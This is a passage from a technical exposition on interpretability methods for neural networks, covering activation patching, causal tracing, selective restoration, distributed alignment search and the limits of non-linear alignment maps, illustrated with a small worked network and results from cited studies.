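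Juan and colleagues also followed the change through the layers at this next step, comparing its effect on the readout directions with the difference between ordinary runs for the two numbers. The cosine between them rose from 0.11 at layer 44 to 0.72 at layer 45, and reached a median of 0.85 in the final layer. The model therefore converted information that was unreadable to the output at one position into a readable form at the next. They replicated the main findings in a second model, Ministral-3-14B, but have not identified which attention heads carry the information.

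### Content and format

If sending a donor's value along a route changes the output, the route carries something that differs between the two inputs. How precisely we can identify that difference depends on the inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which it usually completes with another number. Adding noise to the number disturbed two heads enough to lower the probability of a numerical completion from 88.1% to about 83%. Giving these heads the activations from a different number left the probability at about 88%. The heads seem to help the model recognise that there is a number, and to have little to do with which number it is.

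Two properties that usually change together need inputs that separate them. The four heads that steer attention in Wang and colleagues' circuit could be passing on the repeated name or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which each of these could stay the same or be reversed, and in which the name could also be unrelated. After they patched the heads' outputs, the model's preference for the right name was approximately

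2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, an unrelated or the reversed name. The heads pass on both, but the position counts for more than twice as much.

A route might carry either a finished answer or a variable that later layers use to compute the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* with models trained to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They edited the internal representation of the current state but left the written text unchanged. In the main model, the next state followed from the edited state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits. When they kept the edit and changed the upcoming move, the next state changed to match, which would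 not have happened if the route carried only a finished answer.

The base-digit study, in which Darade and Thorat changed one input at a time, could use a similar check. Suppose the original prompt is (255, 16, 1) and the donor is (100, 10, 2), whose answer is 01. If the route carries only D, the model should give the digit at position 2 of 255 in base 16, which is 00. Neither prompt has that answer, so it would be hard to explain another way.

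None of these results shows how a route encodes its content. The donor test replaced whole key and value vectors, so D could be written along one direction or spread over many. In the worked network, patching h1 and h2 together has the same effect in the original, rotated and rescaled versions. A path effect through a whole part doesn't depend on the coordinates inside that part, so it can't be used to identify how the part encodes information.

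Juan and colleagues show that the format can differ even within one model. They trained a separate subspace for each combination of addition or subtraction with text or images, and swapping within each subspace changed the answers in most cases. But when they used a text subspace for swaps on images, or the reverse, the swaps had only 53.2% of the effect of those using the subspace trained for that kind of input. After they fitted a rotation and a single scale factor between the two subspaces, a change in the number taken from one kind of input and applied to the other had 91.4% of that effect. Rotation alone gave 71.8%, and rescaling alone gave almost nothing. The swaps within text and within images would not have revealed this difference, because each used directions trained for its own kind of input.

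## Selective restoration of one part of a damaged computation

In selective restoration, a researcher starts with a damaged computation, resets one part to its undamaged value, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns. Path mediation instead starts with a working network and sends a change along one route through it.

### Three runs and a recovery fraction

The procedure takes three runs:

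1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the network an ordinary input and saves its activations.
2. In the damaged run, they add noise to the input, swap it for another input or ablate part of the network.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the damage but return one part to its clean value. The network recomputes everything after that part.

If y is the output, or a score computed from it, then

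recovery = (y_restored − y_damaged) / (y_clean − y_damaged).

A value of 0 means that restoring the part repaired none of the damage, and 1 means that it repaired all of it. Some papers, such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), multiply the fraction by 100. When the damage is a swapped input, the numerator is the effect of patching from the clean input into the damaged one, and the denominator is the total effect.

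The worked network has hidden state (a, a, b, 0) and output y = 2a + b. The clean input (+1, +1) gives y = 3, and the damaged input (−1, −1) gives y = −3. In the damaged run, restoring h1 alone raises y to 1, which recovers 4/6 of the gap. Restoring h3 alone raises y to −1, which recovers 2/6. Restoring h2 or h4 does not change y. The fractions add up to 1 because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units.

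Recovery can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the clean input is (+1, −1) and the damaged one is (−1, +1), the output falls only from 1 to −1. Restoring h1 raises the output to 3, overshooting the clean value as patching did earlier, so the recovery is 2. Restoring h3 instead lowers the output from −1 to −3, so the recovery is −1.

The fraction also becomes unstable when the damage hardly changes the output. If the output weight of h1 were 1.1 instead of 2, the same two inputs would give outputs of 0.1 and −0.1, and restoring h1 would give a recovery of 11. A few such cases can dominate an average of recovery fractions. A safer method is to divide the average gain over all inputs by the average drop.

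### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a restoration method they called causal tracing to look for where a language model recalls facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". For the damaged run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. They then restored the hidden state at one token and one layer at a time, and measured the probability of the right answer.

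The noise lowered this probability in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. States near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also had large effects. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction there, but the peak at the subject was a new finding. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

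Meng and colleagues also restored states while keeping the same token's MLP outputs at their damaged values, which measures a path-specific effect. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer repaired the answer, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

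### How the damage and the metric affect the result

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) repeated this kind of experiment with other kinds of damage, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" instead of adding noise to it. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers hardly stood out with swapped subjects and was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper peak.

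Part of the reason may be that noise disturbs more than the information the researcher wants to remove. In GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences about John and Mary, the three heads that help output "Mary" normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with their roles reversed. After noise, the heads divide their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the earlier heads that direct this attention, recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise had probably damaged something else that restoring these heads didn't repair.

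The amount of noise and the choice of which words to damage also matter. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly, which leaves little to restore. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that write "Mary" when they changed only the repeated name, but found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed the first two names instead.

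The metric can change which token seems most important. Zhang and Nanda damaged the computation with noise, then restored MLPs at different tokens of the subject. The total effect at the last token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. Probability rises steeply with the logits in some ranges and is nearly flat in others. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value.

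Measuring a patch's effect by probability can miss heads that work against the original name, because probability can't fall below zero. After a swap, GPT-2 small gave the original name a probability of only 0.03, so restoring such a head could lower it by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two known heads of this kind when they used probability, but found both with the logit difference. However, a damaged model often strongly favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely leads to less confident predictions overall will also raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the scores of the two answers separately.

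Many studies restore several neighbouring layers together, because a single layer adds little to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may have a joint effect that none has alone, or restoring the window may stop damaged signals from entering between them. Either way, the peak measures the effect of the whole window rather than of any one layer. These problems weaken the claim that factual recall is concentrated at a particular layer and token more than they weaken the evidence that middle layers contribute to it.

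### Copies joined by OR and by AND

Restoration and removal can give opposite results for the same part. Suppose a later unit reads two copies of a variable, c1 and c2, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the damaged run. The result depends on how the unit combines them:

| Output of the later unit | Clean run with one copy removed | Damaged run with one copy restored |
|---|---|---|
| c1 OR c2 | 1 (no loss) | 1 (full repair) |
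| c1 AND c2 | 0 (complete loss) | 0 (no repair) |
| (c1 + c2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing a part from an intact network tests whether the part is necessary, while restoring it in a damaged network tests whether it is sufficient with the rest still damaged. If two parts feed an OR gate, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary, so restoring one recovers the output but removing one has no effect. With an AND gate the results are reversed, because the output needs both parts.

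In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to classify connections. Most automated searches for circuits use removal, so they tend to find only some of the connections into an OR gate, or none. Chen and colleagues ran both a removal search and a restoration search. They assigned connections found only by removal to AND gates, those found only by restoration to OR gates, and those found by both to sums. In their experiments, OR gates usually joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates joined different functions that the task needed. The classification is sensitive to thresholds, because if one search is stricter than the other, it misses some connections that belong to sums, and these then look like parts of AND or OR gates.

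Restoring one part can also fully recover the answer when the answer depends on other parts too. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the score of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone repairs the answer, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone fails, because the neuron also depends on the word "Peace". Removal identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

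Restoring a part can repair the output even if that part contributed nothing to it in the clean run. In the version of the worked network with a backup unit, the unit adds k = 2h2(1 − h1²) to the output, and k is zero on every normal input. With the clean input (+1, +1), y is 3. If we damage the network by zeroing both h1 and h2, y falls to 1, and restoring either of them brings it back to 3, as an OR gate would. If we instead damage it by changing a to −1 in the input, y falls to −1, and restoring h2 has no effect because h1² is still 1 and k stays at zero. The recovery for h2 is therefore 1 with the first kind of damage and 0 with the second. Only the second result reflects how the network computes its output on normal inputs.

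### Four kinds of evidence about attention heads

Researchers often assign a role to a component because removing it hurts a task, a probe can read task information from it, and restoring it repairs the damage. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether components that pass these tests also pass a harder one, in which copying a component's activation into another prompt must transfer the requested computation. Quirke used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and five families of simple tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times.

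Quirke collected four kinds of evidence:

- **Necessity:** zeroing a head lowers the log-probability of correct answers in one family of tasks more than in the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple probe can identify the family or the operation from the head's activation.
- **Same-prompt repair:** after zeroing the head everywhere, putting back its clean activation at some positions undoes much of the damage.
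- **Cross-prompt transfer:** moving the activation into a prompt that requests another operation shifts the answer towards the original operation, by more than suitable controls do.

In the repair test, the researcher restores the ablated head at only the prompt positions or only the answer positions, which shows when the model needs the head. Restoring it at every position would only undo the ablation.

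Clock arithmetic in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other family. For the leading head, restoring prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring answer positions repaired only 6%. A plausible interpretation is that this head extracts from the request whether to add or subtract and passes that information to the rest of the model.

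Quirke then took the head's activation from a prompt about adding time and put it into one about subtracting time. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but that alone doesn't establish a successful transfer. The corresponding rise was 1.338 when both prompts involved the same operation, and the scores of impossible answers and other distractors also rose. The activation had carried over a good deal of the source prompt's context, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

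The other cases were no better. Of the eight heads or groups of heads that Quirke reports as needed mainly at prompt positions, three had broad effects like this one, and the other five had almost no effect or moved the answer the wrong way. Recovery for some of them was close to 1 or slightly above it. Decodability did not distinguish the selected heads either, because randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families of tasks at least as well.

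The worked network gives the same combination of results if we again treat h2 and h3 as one part. The pair is needed and readable, and restoring it after an ablation repairs the damage, but it can't transfer a change in *a* to another input. A real head could likewise be needed for one piece of information it carries while a probe reads a different one.

Failed transfers mean little unless the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran positive controls. In one, giving Qwen a direction computed from examples of the task raised its success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt didn't specify which comparison to make. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested the opposite comparison, a case closer to the head experiments.

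For the other control, Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract modulo 10. One of the three networks stored the choice of operation in a compact state, and adding a direction switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random direction of the same size. The other two had no strong state of this kind, so they couldn't be used to test the method. Both successes involved the residual stream, and neither shows that the method would detect an instruction carried by an attention head in a full-sized model.

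Quirke also added a direction from which plus or minus could be read to Qwen's residual stream while it solved problems such as (a + b) × c. None of the 32 attempts in either direction produced the answer for the other operation. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate had an upper end of 10.9%, which rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed for technical reasons before the intervention.

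The full transfer test, with all its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task family, and the study lacks complete confidence intervals for these results. It also tested only selected attention heads. Moving one head's activation tests whether that activation is sufficient on its own, while the rest of the target prompt still specifies the original operation. If the model needs several signals together, as in an AND gate, each head could carry part of the instruction and still fail the test alone. The results are good evidence that the first three tests don't establish a transferable instruction, but much weaker evidence that these models have none.

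### Restoring some neurons while holding others

Restoring a part of a network measures its effect through every route that leads from it. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, narrowed the measurement by restoring one set of neurons while holding another at its damaged values. They studied SARMAE, a model that receives a quarter of a radar image and reconstructs the rest. The damage was speckle, a grainy noise that appears when radar echoes interfere with one another. Because they generated the scenes themselves, they could score each reconstruction by its correlation with the true scene.

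Thirty-six neurons responded selectively to speckle. Restoring them to their clean values made reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%, even though they seemed the obvious neurons to repair.

Restoring the whole first MLP recovered about 80% of the lost correlation. To find the most useful neurons within it, Singh and Krishna multiplied the change that speckle caused in each neuron by the gradient of the reconstruction score with respect to that neuron. They selected the top 64 of 3,072 neurons using one set of scenes. Restoring those neurons on another set recovered 44.1% of the lost correlation, while restoring each of three random sets of 64 recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%.

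The content of the restored activations mattered, not just their size. Clean activations from the right scene recovered 44.4%, but those from a different scene gave −20.2%, even after Singh and Krishna scaled the two edits to the same size at every position.

The 64 neurons could still have worked by correcting the speckle-selective ones in later layers. Singh and Krishna tested this on 72 new scenes. Speckle lowered the average correlation from 0.951 to 0.678, and restoring the 64 neurons raised it to 0.801, a gain of 0.123. They then restored the 64 neurons again while holding all 36 selective neurons at the values they had in the damaged run. The share of the gain that a hold removes is

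(r_restored − r_restored and held) / (r_restored − r_damaged),

where r is the average correlation. The hold removed 3.5% of the gain, so 96.5% remained.

This tests which route the restored signal takes to the output. The signal can still take other routes, but any part of the gain that depends on a change in the held neurons disappears. The test is meaningful only if the restoration changes those neurons. It couldn't change 3 of the 36, because they are in the first MLP, but it changed the other 33, and the hold reversed those changes.

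Part of the gain passes through three early attention heads in the model's decoder, which draws the missing parts of the image. Holding these heads' value vectors at their damaged values removed 37.4% of the gain. In a separate set of scenes, holding their attention patterns removed only 0.3%. The recovery therefore depends partly on what these heads collect, and hardly at all on changes in where they attend.

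Holding a later unit at its damaged value can also increase the gain from restoration. In the version of the worked network with a counterweight, suppose the damage changes a from +1 to −1. Restoring h1 then raises y by 4, because the direct route adds 6 and the route through the later unit u subtracts 2. If we hold u at its damaged value, the gain rises to 6, so the share of the original gain removed by the hold is −50%. A small share can also mean that another route compensated for the blocked one.

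The experiment held the 36 selective neurons at their damaged values rather than removing them, so they still contributed to the computation. It shows that most of the recovery didn't need these neurons to change, but not that the model could do without them.

The useful neurons also depend on the task and the model. In a similar model trained on ordinary photographs, restoration worked best in the third MLP. When Singh and Krishna used SARMAE to classify land cover, restoring the whole first MLP recovered 21.9% of the loss, but restoring the same 64 neurons had no clear effect. They also cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that causal tracing, which shows where restoring an activation helps on a given input, doesn't reliably identify the best layer for editing a fact by changing the weights.

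### Restoring a state and restoring its reader

All these experiments restore activations but not weights, so they can't repair a network whose activations are intact but whose later weights no longer use them. If we set the output weight of h1 in the worked network to zero, the output becomes b. The hidden state is still (a, a, b, 0), so no activation needs restoring. Returning the weight to 2 restores the original output.

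Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this kind of damage in small networks that compress 16 features into four hidden units and then reconstruct them:

h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

Here b is a list of biases, constants that the network adds before applying ReLU. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions in the hidden state. Samanta and colleagues trained the networks to stop reporting B while still reporting the other features. They kept E fixed, so each input still produced the same hidden state, and only the part of the network that reads the hidden state could change.

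After this training, the output for B was almost always zero. Its AUROC for detecting B was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Samanta and colleagues then reset a single number, the bias of B's output, to a value they had saved before the suppression. The average AUROC over 100 networks rose to 0.815.

Suppose the weighted sum for B's output is 0.8 when B is present, −0.8 when A is present, and 0 when neither is. With a bias of −1, all three totals are negative, so ReLU turns them into zeros. With a bias of −0.1, the output is 0.7 when B is present and 0 in the other two cases. Changing the bias can restore a difference that ReLU had removed, but it can't change the order of the weighted sums.

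The repair was incomplete. At a threshold that gave about 1% false positives, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. In a separate group of 30 networks, suppression lowered AUROC from 0.853 to 0.504. Resetting only the bias raised it to 0.820, resetting only B's output weights raised it to 0.557, and resetting both restored the original output exactly.

Samanta and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which made the suppressed output large again but did not restore correct detection. In the example above, with a bias of −1, the output becomes 0.2 when B is present, 1.8 when A is present and 1 when neither is, so it is lowest for the feature it should detect. In the trained networks, the AUROC was 0.159. A researcher who tested only inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and might have called it a recovery. The same risk exists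 in any restoration experiment that measures the score of the right answer without checking inputs for which that answer is wrong.

Resetting a reader provides evidence about what the hidden state still contains and how the earlier network read it. It doesn't show that the suppressed network uses B to produce this output, because the experimenter had to change the network to make it do so. The reset also requires a saved copy of the old bias. Holding E fixed guaranteed that the hidden state would survive, so the experiment doesn't show that suppression normally leaves a feature's representation intact.

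When Samanta and colleagues let E change at the same rate as the other weights, the length of B's direction in the hidden state fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. The old bias then gave an AUROC of 0.501, and a linear probe on the hidden state scored 0.511. Training the network to reconstruct only the other features, not B, shrank B's direction almost as much, because B interfered with them in the shared space. A more flexible probe still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, but adding a little noise to the hidden state reduced this to 0.502.

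## Learning which subspace to swap

Patching, path mediation and selective restoration all require the researcher to choose which part of the network to change. If the part can be any subspace, there are infinitely many choices, so researchers often find one by training instead of picking it by hand. The training target usually comes from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

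Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. If the match is right, swapping a variable's value in the algorithm predicts the effect of swapping the matching part of the network. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to get from the network to the algorithm: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and treating several values as the same.

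The worked network has hidden state (a, a, b, 0) and output weights (2, 0, 1, 4). A possible algorithm for it is

A = a, y = 2A + b.

Suppose we match A to h1. If we run the algorithm on the base (−1, +1) but give A the value it has on the source (+1, −1), the output is 2 · 1 + 1 = 3. Patching h1 from the same source into the same base also makes the network output 3. If we match A to h2 instead, the algorithm still outputs 3, but patching h2 makes the network output −1.

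Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. For language models, researchers usually compare only the most likely token. The worked network has four possible inputs and so 16 ordered pairs. Matching A to h1 gives an IIA of 100%. Matching it to h2 gives 50%, because half the pairs have the same a in both inputs, and for those pairs the swap should change nothing. An IIA of 50% may therefore be no evidence that a match is correct.

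The match is essential to the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

Early work matched an algorithm's variables only to groups of whole units, which can miss a correct match. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs, each 0 or 1, are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94. If we replace the first unit with its value on (1, 1), which is 0.60, the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false". In an algorithm that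 stores each input as a variable, replacing the first variable in the same way gives "true". But if we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the network and the algorithm agree for every pair of examples we swap between.

### Distributed alignment search

In that example we knew the rotation. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds one by gradient descent:

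1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Start with a random matrix P whose k columns are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The columns span the subspace.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and save the activations h_b and h_s at the chosen place.
4. Run the base again, with its activation replaced by h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).
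5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap, and adjust P to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over many pairs, then measure IIA on new pairs.

The matrix PPᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and removes the rest. The formula in step 4 therefore gives the base activation the source's values inside the subspace and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. The loss in step 5 is usually cross-entropy,

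L = −Σ log p(y* | base, swap),

where y* is the algorithm's answer after its swap, p is the probability that the patched network gives to that answer, and the sum runs over the training pairs. The method's output is the subspace and its IIA.

The researcher has to set k by hand, and finding a good value can take many attempts. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) instead learns a number between 0 and 1 for each rotated coordinate, which determines how much of that coordinate to swap.

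Geiger and Wu's team tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects, w, x, y and z, and determines whether (w = x) = (y = z). DAS found subspaces for the two inner comparisons with an IIA of 100%. It also reached 100% on a language model that classified whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". For that task, the proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second.

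The two perfect scores reflected different kinds of representation. The researchers could split the language model's subspace into one representation of each word, so it held the two words rather than the relation between them. They could not split the subspaces for w = x and y = z in this way. A network can therefore have an IIA of 100% even if it stores the values that determine a variable and combines them later.

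### Two directions with the same effect

In the worked network, an IIA of 100% also does not determine a unique direction for a. For the base (−1, +1) and the source (+1, +1), the difference in activations, h_s − h_b, is (2, 2, 0, 0). Swapping along a unit direction d adds d times dᵀ(h_s − h_b) to the base activation.

If d is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is h1 alone, the swap adds (2, 0, 0, 0) and the hidden state becomes (+1, −1, +1, 0). If d is (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, which is an equal mix of h1 and h2, the swap adds (2, 2, 0, 0) and the hidden state becomes (+1, +1, +1, 0). The output is 3 in both cases, so swapping along either direction produces the full total effect of 4.

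For every other pair, both swaps also give 2a′ + b, where a′ comes from the source and b from the base, because h1 and h2 are equal in every ordinary run. Both directions therefore have an IIA of 100%, and testing more pairs of this kind can't distinguish them.

We can tell from the weights that the network reads a from h1, because the output doesn't depend on h2. We could also create an artificial state in which the copies differ, such as (+1, −1, b, 0). If the network read a from the average of the two copies, which is zero here, the output would be b. The output is instead 2 + b, as expected if the network reads h1.

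Each direction is correct for a different purpose. The equal mix is the direction in which the activation moves when a changes, while h1 is the direction in that plane that the output depends on. Swapping can still distinguish some networks. If the output weights are (1, 1, 1, 4), a swap along the mix still raises y by 4, but a swap along h1 raises it by only 2.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

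DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general method as using an invertible function, called an alignment map, to turn the activation into separate subspaces for the variables, plus a remainder that doesn't affect behaviour. This function could be non-linear.

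Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted alignment maps, a network can match any algorithm that computes the same outputs, under five assumptions:

- the number of possible inputs is finite, or infinite but countable, as with all strings of text;
- different inputs always lead to different activations, at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output is the clear first choice for some activation;
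- the network has enough units, in the right order of layers, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The proof uses the fact that each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable of any algorithm from that activation. A swap can create a combination of values that no input produces. The map then only has to send this combination to an unused activation for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations, because there are only countably many possible swaps, while uncountably many activations lead to any given answer.

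We can build such a map for the worked network. Suppose someone claims that the network first computes V = ab and then outputs 2Vb + b. This formula gives the right outputs, since b² = 1 and so Vb = a, but the network never multiplies a by b. Let the alignment map reverse the signs of the first two units whenever h3 is negative, which turns (a, a, b, 0) into (ab, ab, b, 0). We then replace the base's first two coordinates with the source's and undo the map, using the base's value of h3.

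For the base (−1, +1) and the source (−1, −1), the mapped states are (−1, −1, +1, 0) and (+1, +1, −1, 0). The swap gives (+1, +1, +1, 0), and the output rises from −1 to 3, as the algorithm predicts for V = 1. The alignment map performs the multiplication, and the same procedure works for all 16 pairs, so the false algorithm has an IIA of 100%.

No linear subspace of any size can do this. For the base (+1, +1), the false algorithm requires y to fall by 4 if the source differs only in a or only in b. In a linear network with a linear swap, these changes add up, so a source that differs in both would lower y by 8, from 3 to −5, whereas the algorithm requires y to stay at 3.

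The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely give different activations for different inputs, if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail for models with a large vocabulary and a narrow hidden state, although in practice language models seem able to produce every token. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find the map from a limited number of examples, or that the map will work on new inputs.

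### Matching untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: one that uses individual units, a rotation (as in ordinary DAS), and an invertible neural network. They first tested these maps on the task of comparing two pairs of objects. In a trained three-layer network, the rotation scored much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which would suggest that the network no longer holds the comparisons there in a simple form. With the invertible network, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random weights.

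They then used sentences like the earlier ones about John and Mary. The proposed variable was whether the sentence repeats the first or the second name it introduced. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only those with at least 160 million learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. For models with random weights, the match was perfect. These networks violate the theorem's last assumption, so matching is possible in practice even where the proof doesn't apply.

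However, IIA was low when the test sentences used names that did not appear in training, even though the same maps had passed an ordinary test on held-out sentences. The maps had therefore learned something about particular names. A test on new data can reveal this, which is reassuring, but only if it uses the right kind of new data, in this case new names.

### The case for restricting the map

These results are a strong argument for limiting what the map can compute. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. The rotation's score approached perfect only at the end of training and roughly followed the model's own accuracy, so it at least measures something about the model.

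But restricting the maps to linear ones also needs justification, and Sutter and colleagues say they can't give a formal one. A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, while a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that aren't there. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Probes large enough to memorise random tags pose a similar problem, and researchers never agreed on a solution to that either.

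The dilemma is more serious if networks often use non-linear codes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that learned clearly non-linear codes when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports no known example, as of August 2025, of such a code for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although some linear features need several dimensions. Rotations are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but a low score with a rotation is weak evidence that a variable is absent.

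A high score with a linear map isn't conclusive either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed the algorithms that match small networks and found that several can match the same network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that join two unrelated directions, one that separates sentences about men from sentences about women and one that makes the next verb singular or plural. Swapping along a combination of the two makes the subject's gender seem to determine whether the model writes "is" or "are". They found such false matches in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

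In the experiments with names, rotations sometimes had an IIA higher than the network's accuracy on the task. This is odd because the swap only moves information that the network computed itself.

### A part that does more than the whole

The same oddity appears in effect sizes. The CausalGym benchmark (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares methods for locating grammatical variables by how far a swap moves the model's answer. DAS scores two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation, even though the whole activation contains the part that DAS swaps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates whether the excess comes from the network or the method.

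The reference is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a place with the activation from the source run. It involves no training, so it can only pass on what the network computed there. At the final state (the residual stream at the last position, after the last block), its effect equals the total effect, because the output depends on nothing else that differs between the two runs.

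Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the change in the activation, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by about wᵀv. A swap along P adds PPᵀΔ, and a swap of everything at right angles to P adds Δ − PPᵀΔ. These sum to Δ, so their effects sum to wᵀΔ, the effect of whole-state patching. To this approximation, one of the two swaps can have a larger effect than whole-state patching only if the other moves the output in the opposite direction.

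For a single direction d of length 1, the effect is (wᵀd)(dᵀΔ). For one pair of inputs, its largest possible value is

½(wᵀΔ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖),

which the direction halfway between w and Δ attains. This is larger than wᵀΔ unless w and Δ point in the same direction.

These formulas are exact for the worked network because it is linear. Its w is always (2, 0, 1, 4), and raising a by 1 gives Δ = (1, 1, 0, 0). The total effect is then 2, and the largest effect of a single direction is ½(2 + √21 · √2), or about 4.24.

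| Direction swapped | Its effect | Effect of everything at right angles to it |
|---|---|---|
| h2 | 0 | 2 |
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal mix of h1 and h2 | 2 | 0 |
| Halfway between h1 and the equal mix | 2.41 | −0.41 |
| Best direction | 4.24 | −2.24 |

Each row adds up to 2. The best direction is about (0.71, 0.44, 0.13, 0.54), and the swap adds (0.81, 0.50, 0.15, 0.62) to the hidden state. The swap changes h3 and h4, although changing *a* affects neither, and 2.47 of its total effect of 4.24 comes from the dormant pathway through h4. This direction has more than twice the effect of h1 but is a worse description of how the network handles *a*.

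### Losses that reward a larger effect

Cross-entropy favours such directions because it keeps falling as confidence in the right answer grows. Suppose that y in the worked network is the log odds of "plus" over "minus". For the base (−1, +1) and the source (+1, +1), whole-state patching gives y = 3 and a loss of log(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. Swapping along the best direction gives y = 7.48 and a loss of about 0.0006. Training on this loss therefore favours an output that the network doesn't produce on any input. A squared error that compares the output with 3 would penalise the overshoot.

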